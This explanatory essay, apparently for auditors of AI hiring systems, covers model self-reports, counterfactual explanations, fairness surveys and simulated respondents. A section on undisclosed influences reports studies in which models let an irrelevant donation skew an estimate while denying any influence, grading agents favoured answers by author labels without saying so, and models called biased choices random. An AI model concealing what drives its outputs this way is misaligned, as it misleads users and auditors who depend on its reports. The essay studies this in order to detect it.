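An auditor usually doesn't need to settle this. If the stated weights predict the system's decisions in the cases that matter, the company can use them whatever the mechanism. The mechanism becomes important when the system changes, because a stored description can go out of date. In the Qwen experiments, learning new preferences at first made the models' reports less accurate, and only the largest model began to recover. Two of the smaller models learned to choose well but ended with reports negatively correlated with their choices. Retraining a screener on recent hiring decisions could therefore change whom it recommends and make its self-description less accurate, so the auditor has to repeat the comparison afterwards.

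The mechanism behind the report would also matter for rare conflicts, where an auditor has too few decisions to check the report against. A reliable test of whether the real decision process causes the report, known here as grounding, would be valuable in these cases, but it would require access to the system's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

### Predicting how a changed case would be decided

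A rejected applicant is more likely to ask what would have changed the decision than about weights. If the system answers that two more years of experience would have been enough, she might spend two years getting it. The auditor can test the answer immediately by adding two years of experience to her application and submitting it in a new session.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a prediction for every combination of feature values and find exactly where each model changed its answer.

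When asked for a change that would reverse their prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To bring the predicted value of a house above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often proposed changes too small to reverse the prediction. On the income task, the share that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest effective change only 15% of the time.

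Unstable predictions don't explain the failures. The researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the changes that failed at first failed under every wording. An answer of "ten more years" may discourage an applicant who needs only one, while "six more months" may lead her to reapply and be rejected again.

More capable models may do better, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on judging the sentiment of a text and whether one statement follows from another. The larger models were much more likely to propose edits that reversed their own answers. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between success and general ability. The tasks may account for the difference, because changing the tone of a review doesn't require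 finding an exact numerical threshold. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so an auditor should run the test on the system in use.

Training can also help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a program that finds odd behaviour in models, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers trained models on thousands of such results to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Their predictions improved, including on new prompts from a different source.

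Tools for reading a model's internal activity were less useful. When Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to an AI agent, it predicted the effects of edits no better than it did with only the transcript. They also point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. An auditor with a specific change in mind will nearly always learn more by doing this than by asking the model.

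An explanation might still help a recruiter who can't run experiments. Auditors could test this with the method from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which people predicted a model's answers to changed questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanation is informative if recruiters' predictions improve and misleading if they get worse, even if it sounds sensible.

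### Forced choices and neutral answers

The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on which answers the auditor allows. Mahajan and colleagues compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings inferred from the models' decisions in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. In some versions, the models could answer that two values were equal or that the choice depended on the situation.

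| Stated values | Decisions in dilemmas | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely between models |
| May stay neutral | Must choose | Markedly higher (from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| May stay neutral | May stay neutral | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the comparisons between stated values, this removed weak preferences that a forced choice would have recorded as real ones. In the dilemmas, some models stayed neutral so often that few decisions remained to rank, so the low agreement in the last row doesn't show that these models act against their values. The models also gave neutral answers in at least 48% of the comparisons between stated values. The high agreement in the second row therefore covers only the preferences they stated, and doesn't show that they can describe their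 priorities accurately in general.

More capable models were more self-consistent when the format let them stay neutral about values but required them to decide the dilemmas. Under the other two formats, capability and self-consistency were not significantly related.

An auditor should give the system the same kinds of choices it faces in use. If the hiring system has to recommend one of two applicants, the test should force a choice between them. If it can refer close cases to a recruiter, the test should allow that too. When asked to state its trade-offs, the system should be able to answer that it has no fixed preference, because this may be true. The report should then give the share of these answers beside the agreement figure.

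Wording can also produce a gap. Gu and colleagues asked models to endorse or reject ten paraphrases of a principle, then gave them concrete choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probability of following a principle shifted by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one example, the researchers asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then asked whether a nurse who walked into a room was "she" or "he", with no neutral option.

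If a model consistently chose "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, that would be a real contradiction, but a single answer wouldn't be, because the model had to choose one pronoun. In some of the other pairs, the two questions don't measure the same preference. In one pair, the first question is whether people value looks over money in a partner, and the second has the model choose a partner while playing a character. A model can believe that most people care about looks and still choose differently for a particular character.

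### Influences that a system does not disclose

Stated weights can also be incomplete. A hiring system might correctly report how it weighs experience against test scores but omit that an applicant's former employer affects the result. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested for such influences by changing a detail that should have been irrelevant and checking whether the model disclosed its effect.

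In one test, a user asked for the most accurate possible estimate of a quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers then swapped the sides. A model unaffected by the donation would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6.

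In one run, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was below 40 million spots. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, then went down to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that the bet had no influence. Qwen models were often more open and wrote that they were aiming for the good side. Claude models did worst on disclosure, though Betley and colleagues note that they developed most of their tests on Claude models.

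The models may instead have been trying to please the user, who had mentioned the good cause. The researchers checked this with a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would pick the charity. Claude models still favoured the user, but less strongly, which suggests that trying to please the user explains part of the effect. It doesn't explain why the models, in their reasoning, denied any influence on the estimate. The results don't show whether the models were unable to detect what they were doing or misrepresented it.

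In a test closer to hiring, coding agents graded answers in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet attributed the answers to different AI models, although a single model had written them all. The agents gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models, and their reports to the user mostly did not indicate that the labels had affected the scores. Instructing the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. An auditor could run the same test on a hiring system by swapping the names of universities or former employers.

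This agrees with the earlier finding that Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or sex in the hiring decisions that those details had changed. A suspicious factor mentioned in the reasoning gives the auditor a good lead, but the auditor still has to test factors it doesn't mention by changing them and comparing the results.

A system's claim to have chosen at random needs checking. When Betley and colleagues asked models to pick randomly between two leisure activities for a user, GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher in a separate session, and mostly presented the choice as random. A company that needs to break a tie between two equally good applicants should use a random number generator rather than ask a model.

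## Asking affected people whether a system is fair

An auditor has to ask the people a system affects whether they regard it as fair, because testing its decisions and checking its description of itself can't show this. The result depends on whom the auditor asks, what those people know about the system and what kind of question they answer.

### Whom to ask

Applicants whom the hiring company invited to interview are the easiest to survey because they are still answering its emails, but they also have the least to complain about. Suppose the system advances 100 applicants, 80% of whom think the process was fair, and rejects 100, 30% of whom think so. If 60 of the advanced applicants and 20 of the rejected ones reply to the survey, the company could report that about 68% of respondents call its process fair, when only 55% of all applicants do. The auditor can correct for this by weighting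 the replies, since the company knows how many people it rejected, provided that respondents resemble non-respondents with the same outcome.

Developers would give different answers from the public. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed AI practitioners, paid online workers and a sample matched to the US population. Each person picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. Among the public, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked fairness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. When fairness and performance conflicted, the public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned further towards fairness.

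Politics explains part of the difference, since 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public. Most of the practitioners had also volunteered through Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, so an auditor can't guess people's priorities from their histories. Respondents favoured performance for medical diagnosis but fairness for bank loans, so the hiring company would learn little from a survey about AI in general.

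Some studies use members of the public as stand-ins for the people affected. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, asked 110 people to audit descriptions of government AI systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group that the researchers expected the system to put at risk, but on average they named about 52% of the expected groups. They usually noticed race but often missed age and gender. When parents were an expected group, 29% of the answers mentioned them.

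A panel would do better than one person. If each member had a 29% chance of thinking of parents, independently of the others, a panel of five would miss them 18% of the time and a panel of ten about 3% of the time. But people with similar lives tend to overlook the same things, so recruiting a few parents would be more reliable than recruiting more people at random.

### What to tell them

Most applicants know little about the system that screened them. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people judge a system's fairness mainly by their own idea of how it works, which may be wrong. An applicant who wrongly believes that the software reads her social media posts may base her rating on that belief.

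Giving people information can fix this, but it can also steer their judgements. Jackson and colleagues first showed participants an example audit by Eric, a fictional social worker concerned about housing and employment. They acknowledge that this example may have prompted participants to think about social equity. But background facts don't always have much effect. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), telling people that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups slightly lowered their ratings of its procedural fairness and had no effect on their other fairness ratings.

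An auditor can measure how information affects judgements of fairness by randomly varying what applicants are told. Half the applicants surveyed could receive a plain description of a company's hiring system, and the other half could also receive its selection rates for men and women. If 70% of the first group call the system fair but only 40% of the second group do, the company's good rating depends on applicants not knowing those rates.

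### What each method measures

| Method | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after a real decision | How people regard their own treatment | People who got what they wanted give higher ratings |
| Hypothetical cases | Reactions to features that the auditor controls | People may react differently when they need the job |
| Pairwise comparisons | Which of two options people prefer or find more urgent | The preferred option may still be unacceptable |
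| Interviews | People's reasons, including concerns the auditor hadn't foreseen | Few people take part, and the interviewer can influence them |
| Deliberation | What a group can accept after discussion | Confident speakers can dominate, and a compromise can hide a conflict |

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports the criticism that hypothetical scenarios alone can miss the social setting in which people use a system. For example, someone who only imagines being rejected doesn't have to worry about whether they can still pay the rent. Scenarios are still useful for finding out which feature of a system people object to, because researchers can vary one feature at a time, while real applicants experience them all at once.

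### Ratings and favourable outcomes

People judge a system to be fairer when it decides in their favour. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this on 579 workers at Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They told the workers that a new algorithm would decide who qualified for better-paid tasks. Some workers saw error rates of about 6% for every group. Others saw very unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The researchers then told each worker that the algorithm had passed or failed them. They had actually picked the result at random, as they explained to the workers afterwards.

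Workers who failed rated the algorithm's fairness 1.03 points lower on a seven-point scale than workers who passed. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by only 0.40 points. Failing lowered ratings even among workers who had expected to fail.

If the effect were the same size at the hiring company, advancing 60% of applicants instead of 40% would raise the average rating by about 0.2 points, even if nothing else about the process improved. Similarly, if 50% of men and 30% of women advanced, men's average rating would be about 0.2 points higher than women's, even if men and women with the same result gave the same ratings. The auditor should therefore report ratings separately for people who advanced and people who didn't. The auditor should also include the overall averages, because if the system rejected women unfairly, their low ratings are justified.

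The 1.03 points may not all reflect judgements of fairness, because the researchers averaged the answers to six questions, including whether the process would make mistakes and whether it would lead to great hiring decisions. A worker who failed may have doubted the algorithm's competence more than its fairness. An auditor can distinguish the two by reporting the answers to each question separately.

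Some workers judged unequal error rates more harshly when they knew more about the algorithm's origins. Unequal error rates lowered the algorithm's rating by about one point more when an outside company had built it than when the organisation's own staff had, and by about half a point more when the organisation published details of how it worked. A company with a biased system could therefore get better ratings by disclosing less, which is another reason not to treat a high rating as proof of fairness.

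Later researchers have designed their studies to avoid the effect, for example by withholding people's own results from them or by asking job seekers about a system before it has assessed them.

### Choosing between hypothetical systems

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) took the second approach with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each of 1,919 US job seekers made eight choices between two hiring systems. The table shows how much each feature raised the probability that they chose a system.

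| Change to the system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejecting 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A person makes the final decision, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A person reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 |

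Job seekers valued a right of appeal about equally whether wrongful rejections were at 10% or 30%. The difference was less than 3 percentage points, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 5 points as negligible. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more in systems that made more mistakes, so the result suggests that they value being able to challenge a decision partly for its own sake. However, respondents were not told how often appeals succeeded, so they may have assumed that appeals were equally useful in every system.

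Respondents may have placed little value on a bias audit because they were told only that one was available, not whether the system had passed it. They were also asked which system they would prefer to be evaluated by, which is different from asking which one is fair. An applicant might prefer a human recruiter because she expects to win him over, not because she thinks he is fairer.

### How lay people choose criteria

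Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI training to decide how to measure a model's fairness. In most surveys, experts have already made those decisions. Participants examined a model that classifies loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In sessions of nearly two hours, they chose the features on which the model shouldn't discriminate, picked a fairness metric for each one and set the maximum unfairness they would accept. The researchers never told participants how the model would classify them, so that a favourable outcome wouldn't influence their judgements.

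The 26 people in the analysis chose six features on average, whereas experts working with the same data often check only age, sex and foreign-worker status. Those three were the participants' most common choices, but 15 people also objected to differences based on whether an applicant had a telephone on record, and 10 to differences based on the purpose of the loan. Many of their reasons were about relevance, and one participant called the telephone question "just nonsense".

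Participants paired a feature with a metric 128 times. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 pairings. It requires a prediction to stay the same when only the paired feature changes, which is the idea behind a matched-input test. In another 28 pairings, participants devised their own metric, usually by combining existing ones. Nobody chose equal selection rates, the criterion behind the impact ratio.

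This result is relevant to auditors who plan to report only impact ratios, but it doesn't count against impact ratios in every setting. The loan data included a label for each applicant's actual credit, so participants could choose metrics that compare predictions with outcomes. Hiring records rarely allow such comparisons, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed.

Participants also set strict limits, accepting average deviations of about 3% to 6% for the most popular pairings. The four-fifths rule allows 20%, and a common standard among developers allows 10%. These percentages refer to different metrics, so a lower one isn't necessarily stricter, but they suggest that the public may expect more than the law requires.

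The researchers excluded four of the study's 30 participants because those four thought a fair model was one that used the right information to judge whether people could repay, and weren't interested in comparing its results across groups. Excluding them made sense in a study of outcome metrics, but an auditor who did the same would discard a sincere view of fairness. Ten of the remaining 26 changed their priorities during the session, so a quick survey may record opinions that people would revise after thinking for an hour.

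### Negotiating a shared metric

An audit can't use a different criterion for every applicant, so people have to agree on which to use. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same research team, tested a procedure for reaching agreement, named after its four steps of explaining, asking, reviewing and negotiating.

Eighteen people without AI training first learned about eight fairness metrics in individual sessions and ranked their favourites. Seven put conditional statistical parity first. It requires equal approval rates among people who share a relevant feature, such as the same level of savings. Most of the others preferred metrics that compare individuals. The researchers then formed three teams of six with mixed preferences and asked each team to agree unanimously on a metric, though one person didn't attend.

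The first team eliminated unpopular metrics by majority vote, then argued over the last two. It decided to use conditional statistical parity for the main assessment and counterfactual fairness if someone complained. All members of the second team explained their preferences, but none changed their mind. A vote failed because they would accept only a unanimous result, so they combined conditional statistical parity with two individual metrics. Two members dominated the third team's debate. That team chose the same two metrics as the first but gave priority to counterfactual fairness.

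All three teams therefore reached agreement by keeping more than one metric. The first team's solution is practical, because a regular audit can compare groups and a complaint usually concerns one person. But combining metrics can also postpone the hard decision of how much of one to give up when a real model can't satisfy both, and none of the teams had to make that decision. Every negotiator was a potential borrower, so nobody had to defend the lender's interest in avoiding defaults.

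An auditor using this procedure should ask participants again for their private opinions after the discussion. If five of the six still prefer their original metric, the team has a compromise its members can tolerate, and the report shouldn't describe it as a shared view of fairness.

### The crowd audit of persona bias

Deliberating over hundreds of cases takes too long, so *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) used quick comparisons to find out which apparent biases people most wanted investigated.

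To find biases, the researchers first took everyday activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn each one into a choice between two reasonable actions. The model then played 20 invented characters from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. The researchers collected the cases where the groups' choices differed significantly. For example, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, while every other character did. At one event, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones.

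This produced 506 cases from 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group. The researchers were searching for differences and could retry a combination up to three times if they found none, so these figures don't give a rate of bias. At a 5% significance level, four attempts would produce a false alarm in about 19% of combinations with no real difference. Most of the cases are probably still genuine, because when the researchers repeated 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups came out in the same order more than 92% of the time.

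Next, 500 US adults made 8,010 comparisons among those 306 cases, each time choosing which of two cases should get priority for a review of AI bias. The top-ranked case was about socialising before a job interview, and the bottom-ranked one was about extending a child's bedtime reading.

The size of the disparity had little influence on the priority people gave a case. Its correlation with priority was 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity, and the relationship was clear only for political ideology, at 0.26. People gave more priority to cases with higher stakes and to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice. The area of life, such as work or shopping, explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority.

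The size of a disparity had a weak effect partly because of the study's design. Every case had passed a significance test with only 20 characters per group, which requires a large gap, and participants knew that every difference was significant. They never had to compare a large disparity with a trivial one. Even so, auditors who rank problems by impact ratio alone could miss other things that the people in this study cared about.

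The researchers analysed 451 written explanations from 88 participants, many of whom treated the model's choices as claims about real people. Participants objected to differences that looked like stereotypes or seemed arbitrary or hard to believe. In 28 explanations, however, they disregarded a difference because it seemed realistic.

Some of these judgements relied on the participants' own stereotypes. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant complained that this made women look scared of anyone who rang the bell, but another thought it "definitely fits". When male characters phoned a child's carer more often than female characters did, a participant rejected the result on the grounds that women are more attentive to children. The researchers counted 13 explanations that used a stereotype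 to accept a disparity and nine that rejected a disparity because it contradicted one. These made up about 5% of the explanations, so most participants didn't openly reason this way. Still, an auditor who relies on a crowd to spot bias will miss some of the biases that the crowd shares.

### What averages hide

In the crowd audit, two participants who saw the same pair of cases chose the same one only 52.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If every pair divided opinion equally, that would mean a split of about 62 to 38. With enough comparisons, such a split produces a clear ranking. In the statistical model, 70 cases had significantly high or low priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. The ranking alone doesn't show that more than a third of people might have reversed any given comparison.

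The ranking can also understate the concerns of a small group. Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, even though the model repeatedly portrayed non-binary people as avoiding others. A typical sample of 500 includes few non-binary people, so their votes could hardly affect the result. Alexander and colleagues recommend deliberately including people from the communities that a case portrays, and keeping conflicting interpretations alongside the ranking.

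The average effect in a conjoint experiment can run counter to what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of job seekers mildly prefer automated video interviews and are 5 percentage points more likely to choose a system that uses them. The other 40%, some of whom have a speech impairment, strongly dislike them and are 30 points less likely to choose such a system. The average effect is −9 points (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 30), although most people prefer the feature. The company needs to know both the average effect and the majority's preference, but neither is enough to determine what it should do.

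An average rating can hide disagreement. An average of 4 on a seven-point scale could mean that every applicant is indifferent, or that half are very satisfied and half are very dissatisfied. The auditor should publish the full distribution of ratings, broken down by group and by outcome, along with the main reasons dissatisfied people gave.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When Amsterdam tried to build a fair welfare algorithm, affected people objected to more than its error rates, as Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud or error. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and past benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age.

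Leaving them out didn't prevent bias. In the city's tests, an early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers then reweighted the training data, which greatly reduced the gap. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned it.

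Before the pilot, the city had consulted its Participation Council, a body of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project. Its members feared discrimination, but they also objected to the city treating people who ask for help as suspects. Adjusting the training data might have addressed the fear of discrimination, but the other objection would have applied even to a model with identical error rates for every group.

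The pilot's failure doesn't prove the council was right about the principle. If Smart Check had worked, it might have spared many honest applicants an investigation, and some of them might have welcomed that. But the city asked for the council's opinion after deciding what kind of system it wanted. If it had first asked welfare recipients whether they wanted such a system at all, it would have heard the more basic objection before paying to develop one.

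### Whether perceived fairness should decide the verdict

Lindermayr and colleagues argue that a system is fair only if it passes formal checks and the people subject to its decisions judge it to be fair. This would let those people veto an audit's finding that a system is fair.

The case for giving affected people a veto is that choosing between incompatible fairness criteria takes a value judgement, and they have a better claim to make it than the vendor or the auditor because they bear the consequences. They also know about harms that the usual metrics don't cover, such as having nobody to complain to. A system they consider unjust may also fail in practice, because people avoid it or refuse to cooperate.

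The case against asking affected people is that the wrong things can influence their judgements of fairness. People rate a system as fairer when it decides in their favour, they may accept a disparity that fits their prejudices, and a courteous but false explanation can satisfy them. A strict lender could fail an audit based on these judgements because it turns many people down, even if every refusal is correct. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that opinion research can inform ethical decisions but can't replace ethical reasoning. They suggest that developers should have to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference.

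Much of this disagreement goes away if affected people have authority over questions of value but not questions of fact. An auditor can measure whether women advance at 60% of the men's rate, and a survey can't change the result. Before the auditor measures anything, when nobody knows who will win or lose, affected people can help to decide whether such a ratio is tolerable, which differences count as relevant and whether applicants should have a right of appeal, although a majority shouldn't be able to vote away a minority's legal protection.

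If affected people rate a system as unfair, the auditor should have to find out why. If applicants wrongly believe that the system reads their social media posts, the company needs to explain the system better, and if they say that nobody corrects misread CVs, the auditor can check. A good rating shouldn't excuse a failed outcome test, because the people who gave it probably never saw the test's results.

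## Using simulated stakeholders

Surveying applicants is slow and expensive. Tewari (2026) reports in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. An auditor may therefore want to use simulated stakeholders, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as a particular person or member of a group would. The hiring company could have 10,000 simulated applicants rate its process in an afternoon, with a response rate of 100%. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that some researchers also hope to simulate small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups.

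### Building a simulation

The simplest method is a demographic prompt, which gives the model a person's age, sex, race, education and politics and has it answer as that person. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced this as "silicon sampling" in 2023. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online summary of this research, the simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, but the method failed for political independents. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the result matters mainly because it started the field.

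A richer method builds a "digital twin" of one person from their earlier survey answers or an interview. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o. The resulting agents predicted people's answers to a national survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched 68% (0.85 × 0.80), not 85%. The interviews gave no advantage in economic games, which often involve sharing money and so are more relevant to fairness than most survey questions.

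Developers can also train a model on real survey data. In one study of opinion across countries, listed in *Synthetic respondents*, training on the World Values Survey did 34% better than prompting alone on a measure of how closely the distribution of simulated answers matched that of real answers. The simulated answers were still less diverse than people's.

For an audit, the company could build a simulated twin of each applicant from their application and the system's decision. These data would include a lot about the applicant's career but very little about their views on fairness.

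### Comparing simulated and real answers

A simulation can match people in one respect and fail in others, so the auditor needs to compare averages, spread, differences between groups and reactions to a change. Here is an invented result for the hiring company, using ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Real applicants | Simulated applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
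| Average for advanced applicants minus average for rejected ones | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Effect of adding an explanation to the decision email | +0.3 | +0.8 |

This simulation hides much of the disagreement among applicants, and it would lead the company to expect more than twice the real benefit from writing explanations. An auditor who checked only the averages would still approve it. Filling in the last row requires an experiment in which a random half of the real applicants get an explanation and the auditor makes the same change to the simulated applicants' prompts.

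The questions also have to be new to the model. A model that was trained on a survey's published results can reproduce them even if it can't predict the answers to other questions. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* by registering their predictions before the survey began. An auditor can easily do the same, because nobody has yet published what applicants think of this company's system.

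The auditor also needs to know how well any prediction could do. Bafna and colleagues split their real respondents into random halves and checked how closely the two halves' results matched. If the results barely match on which questions divide men and women, a simulation can't reasonably do much better. At a minimum, the simulation should beat a simple statistical prediction, such as the average answer in a person's age group.

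Small errors can matter when they differ between groups. Suppose the simulated ratings are 0.2 too high for men and 0.2 too low for women. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is right, but the gap between men and women is off by 0.4. Hullman and colleagues describe an analysis in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

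### Results on survey questions

Most simulations reproduce averages best. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee et al., 2024) had ChatGPT take on the characteristics of real survey participants and rate their feelings towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings closely matched the real ones, but the ratings varied less. When the researchers used the simulated data to estimate how personal characteristics relate to opinions, 48% of the estimates were wrong, and some reversed the direction of the relationship. The answers also changed with the wording of the prompt and over time, so an auditor who repeated the simulation later might get a different result.

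The errors may be worse for the groups an audit is most concerned with. In a 2025 study by Angelina Wang and colleagues, models answered open questions as members of particular groups, including questions about what it is like to belong to the group. The models' answers tended to resemble what outsiders expect a group to say more than what its members say. An auditor who simulates blind applicants might therefore report sighted people's assumptions about blindness as blind people's views.

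Simulated experiments tend to produce effects that are too large. Hullman and colleagues describe a test on 156 published experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. The success rate fell from 77% to 42% for studies on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. If a simulated experiment shows that a friendlier rejection email would make the process seem fairer, the company has learned little, because the simulation might well have shown an effect even if real people would show none.

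These doubts remain after more recent tests. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes another study in which digital twins did not replicate the views of the individuals they represented.

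Simulations can look more accurate than they are when tested on familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes a simulation that came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. More data and bigger models didn't help. Verasight, which published the study, is a survey company with a commercial interest in human respondents, but the pattern makes sense because models have seen many polls about presidents. A question about one company's hiring software is much more like the newer or less prominent questions.

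Bafna and colleagues had better results with a more modest aim, which was to test whether GPT-4.1 could rank survey questions correctly, for instance from the lowest average answer to the highest. They gave it the profiles and 258 earlier answers of 1,271 people in and around Baltimore, then had it predict the answers to 22 questions in the next year's survey.

| What the questions were ranked by | Model's correlation with real ranking | Correlation between two halves of the real sample |
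|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation ranked questions well on several measures, but the individual percentages were often very inaccurate. For example, 75% of simulated residents wanted to stay in their current home, compared with 30% of real ones. The poor result for conservatives and liberals is partly explained by how little they differed on these local questions, which made even the real ranking unreliable. Training the model on earlier surveys improved the ranking by variance to about 0.44 but hardly changed the rankings by average, place or race.

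The simulated residents also knew more than real residents. The simulation predicted that only 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents. This could distort a fairness survey, because a simulated applicant may answer as if she understands how screening software works, when the real applicant thinks a recruiter read her CV.

### Human and model judgements of fairness

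A model that matches people's opinions on housing or politics may not judge fairness as they do. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this using existing judgements from 150 people, who had each considered ten ways of dividing a pirates' treasure. In one case, the whole treasure is worth $236 to you, and you get a trophy and a jacket worth $73, while three other pirates share the rest.

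This share is proportional because you value it at more than $59, a quarter of the total. But the division may not be envy-free, which requires that you don't prefer anyone else's share. If another pirate gets the stone bust, the diamond and the radio, you would value that share at $101. Han and colleagues also included weaker standards, such as requiring only that one extra item would bring a share up to a quarter of the total.

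Seven models answered the same questions in the same order as the people. The models' answers matched those of their human counterparts 55% to 67% of the time, and the more advanced models did no better than the smaller ones. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61% of the time.

These percentages are hard to interpret because people disagreed with one another. If 70% of people accept a share, a model that always accepts it will match 70% of them. A model that accepts it at random 70% of the time will match only 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²), even though it reproduces the split in opinion. An auditor who picks the simulation with the highest individual accuracy may therefore pick one that leaves out the minority view. Similarly, when Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 on the human answers, the model improved on some questions by giving the most common answer, without getting better at telling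 fair divisions from unfair ones.

The differences in strictness between people and models are clearer evidence. In one comparison, people accepted 80% of shares when they could see only their own share and 86% when they could see everyone's, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19%, respectively. People accepted shares that met only one of the weaker standards about half the time, while the advanced models almost never did. If simulated applicants were this strict, the company could conclude that nearly everyone objects to a process that most real applicants would accept.

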